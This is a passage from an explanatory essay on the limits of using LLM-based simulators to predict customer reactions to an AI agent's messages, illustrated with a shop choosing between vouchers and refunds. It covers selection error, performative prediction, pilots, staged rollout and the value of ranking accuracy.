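For example, suppose 10% of the agent's messages contain something that customers will resent. A simulator that detects 80% of these problems leaves them in 2% of messages. A simulator that tends to miss the same problems as the agent might detect only 20%, which leaves them in 8%.

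This is an inference from how the systems work. The bargaining message is consistent with it, but another model might have approved the same offer. To test it, researchers could have two models write messages, have each model judge both sets, and collect reactions from real recipients. If each model overrates its own messages more than the other's, the writer and simulator share the error when they are the same model. Using a different model as the simulator would then help, though perhaps not much, since combining a GPT model with a Claude model barely reduced the error in Verasight's polls.

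### When people learn the policy

Even a simulator that perfectly predicts how customers react today can become wrong as they learn how the shop responds. Suppose it correctly predicts that 5% will complain about a voucher. A voucher then costs £3.50 on average, less than the £4 refund, so the shop sends vouchers and refunds anyone who complains. Customers tell one another that complaining brings a refund, and after a few more late deliveries, 9% complain, which raises the average cost of a voucher to £4.70, more than the refund.

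The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. Governments were using patterns in past data to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas pointed out that those patterns depended on what people had expected under the old policies, so a new policy could change the patterns.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study what happens when people respond to the use of a predictive model. Let π be the shop's policy, a the action it chooses, and p(r|a, π) the probability of reaction r once customers have adapted to that policy. The shop should judge the policy by

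Σᵣ p(r|a, π) U(a, r)

where U is the value of each outcome, as before. The difference from the earlier formula is that p now depends on π. A simulator built from old records estimates how people reacted under the old policy.

The shop can retrain the simulator on new records, but customers may adapt again if the shop then changes its policy. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the model. It converges on a choice that is best given the behaviour it produces, although a different choice might still have been better overall. For the shop, refunding everyone is stable in this sense if customers who are used to refunds would complain about a voucher more than 6.7% of the time. If they soon forgot the refunds and their complaint rate for vouchers fell back to 5%, the shop could keep switching between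 vouchers and refunds.

Institutions adapt too. If shops learn to word their messages so that few people complain, a regulator may stop relying on complaint numbers and start checking how many customers got their money back.

A one-off test also leaves out what people have already experienced. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose among AI systems and shifted towards those that had answered them correctly. In the second half of the simulation, the most accurate system received 57.8% of the questions if it had been available from the start, but 36.0% if it had just joined the same six competitors. A test that shows each user one answer couldn't have revealed this difference, though its size means little because no real users took part.

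### What the remedies fix

A second simulator that isn't used for selection can reveal selection error. Before their email experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two scorers on separate sets of past experiments. They used one to guide several rounds of rewriting and the other only to check the results.

| Rounds of rewriting | Gain according to the guiding scorer | Gain according to the separate scorer |
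|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A gain of 0.3 means the new text should beat the original about 57% of the time. A second round looked harmless when measured with the guiding scorer, but measurements with the separate scorer showed that it undid part of the improvement, so the team stopped after one round.

This check is useful only to the extent that the two simulators make different errors. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.7, the second simulator will still overestimate the shop's winning wording by about 6.5 points, compared with 9.3 on the first. The check also stops working once developers use it to choose messages.

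A small pilot with real recipients deals with both selection error and shared error. If the shop sends the winning wording to 500 randomly chosen customers, it will find that about 12% complain, not 2.7%, and it can use the same data for the statistical correction described earlier. If it tries five equally good wordings on 500 customers each, luck will make the winner look about 1.7 points better than it is, so the shop should retest the winner on a new group.

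Pilots expose some people to bad messages, but developers can limit how many. In a simulation based on the email results, Lee and colleagues gradually shifted more emails to the versions that were doing well. This cut the engagement lost during testing by about 65% compared with an even split. A simulator can also help developers choose which pilots to run. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* estimates the gain and cost of each possible pilot, and adds pilots until their total estimated cost reaches a budget.

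A short pilot won't detect changes in customers' behaviour, because they won't have had time to learn the policy. To detect those changes, the shop has to keep measuring after the launch. It could give a small random group the other remedy for comparison, although customers in the two groups may talk to each other.

Acting in stages limits the damage from these errors, including ones nobody anticipated. The shop could send 100 vouchers, then 1,000, then the rest, and decide beforehand what complaint rate would make it stop. At a 12% complaint rate, the first stage would cost only £160 more than refunds. But staging works only if reactions arrive before the next stage begins. If complaints take two weeks to arrive, the shop has to wait that long before the next stage, leaving most customers with neither a parcel nor an apology in the meantime.

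Starting with the action that is easier to undo limits the harm from an error but doesn't make the error less likely. The shop can replace a voucher with a refund later, but it can't easily take back a refund, and it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address at all. Changes in behaviour can also be hard to reverse. Customers who have learned that complaining gets them compensation may keep complaining after the shop stops offering it.

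The shop could also ask customers which remedy they want. Some will choose the voucher if it is worth more to them than it costs the shop. If 40% do, and nobody complains about a remedy they chose, the average cost is £3.20. Apart from the cost of asking, this can't cost more than refunding everyone, and it doesn't require predicting who will complain. But the question has to offer a real choice. If the shop instead asks customers whether they would complain about a voucher, those who guess why have a good reason to say yes.

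### When a flawed simulation is better than none

Advocates of simulation argue that even a poor prediction is better than a guess. This is true when the simulator orders the options better than whatever the agent would otherwise use. If the alternative is a random choice among the same wordings, the average gain is

m r τ

where r is the correlation between predicted and true complaint rates. Any positive correlation helps. In the example with 20 wordings that really differ, r is only 0.37, but selection still prevents about 140 complaints and saves the shop about £4,200. If r is negative, as it may have been for the dating profile, a random choice would be better.

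When the options cost the same, a simulation that ranks them correctly is enough to choose the best one. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreated a Facebook experiment on 61 million people. In the simulation, as in the real experiment, messages that used social influence increased voting more than purely informational ones. But the simulated effects were about ten times too large, so a campaign relying on them would have picked the right message and greatly overestimated how many extra people would vote.

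The shop faces both kinds of decision. If it has already decided to send vouchers, the simulator saves it £4,200 by finding a better wording. But suppose that without the simulator it would have refunded everyone. The simulator predicts that only 1.9% of customers will complain if the best wording is used, so the shop switches to vouchers. In fact 10.6% complain, and the shop pays about £11,800 more than the refunds would have cost.
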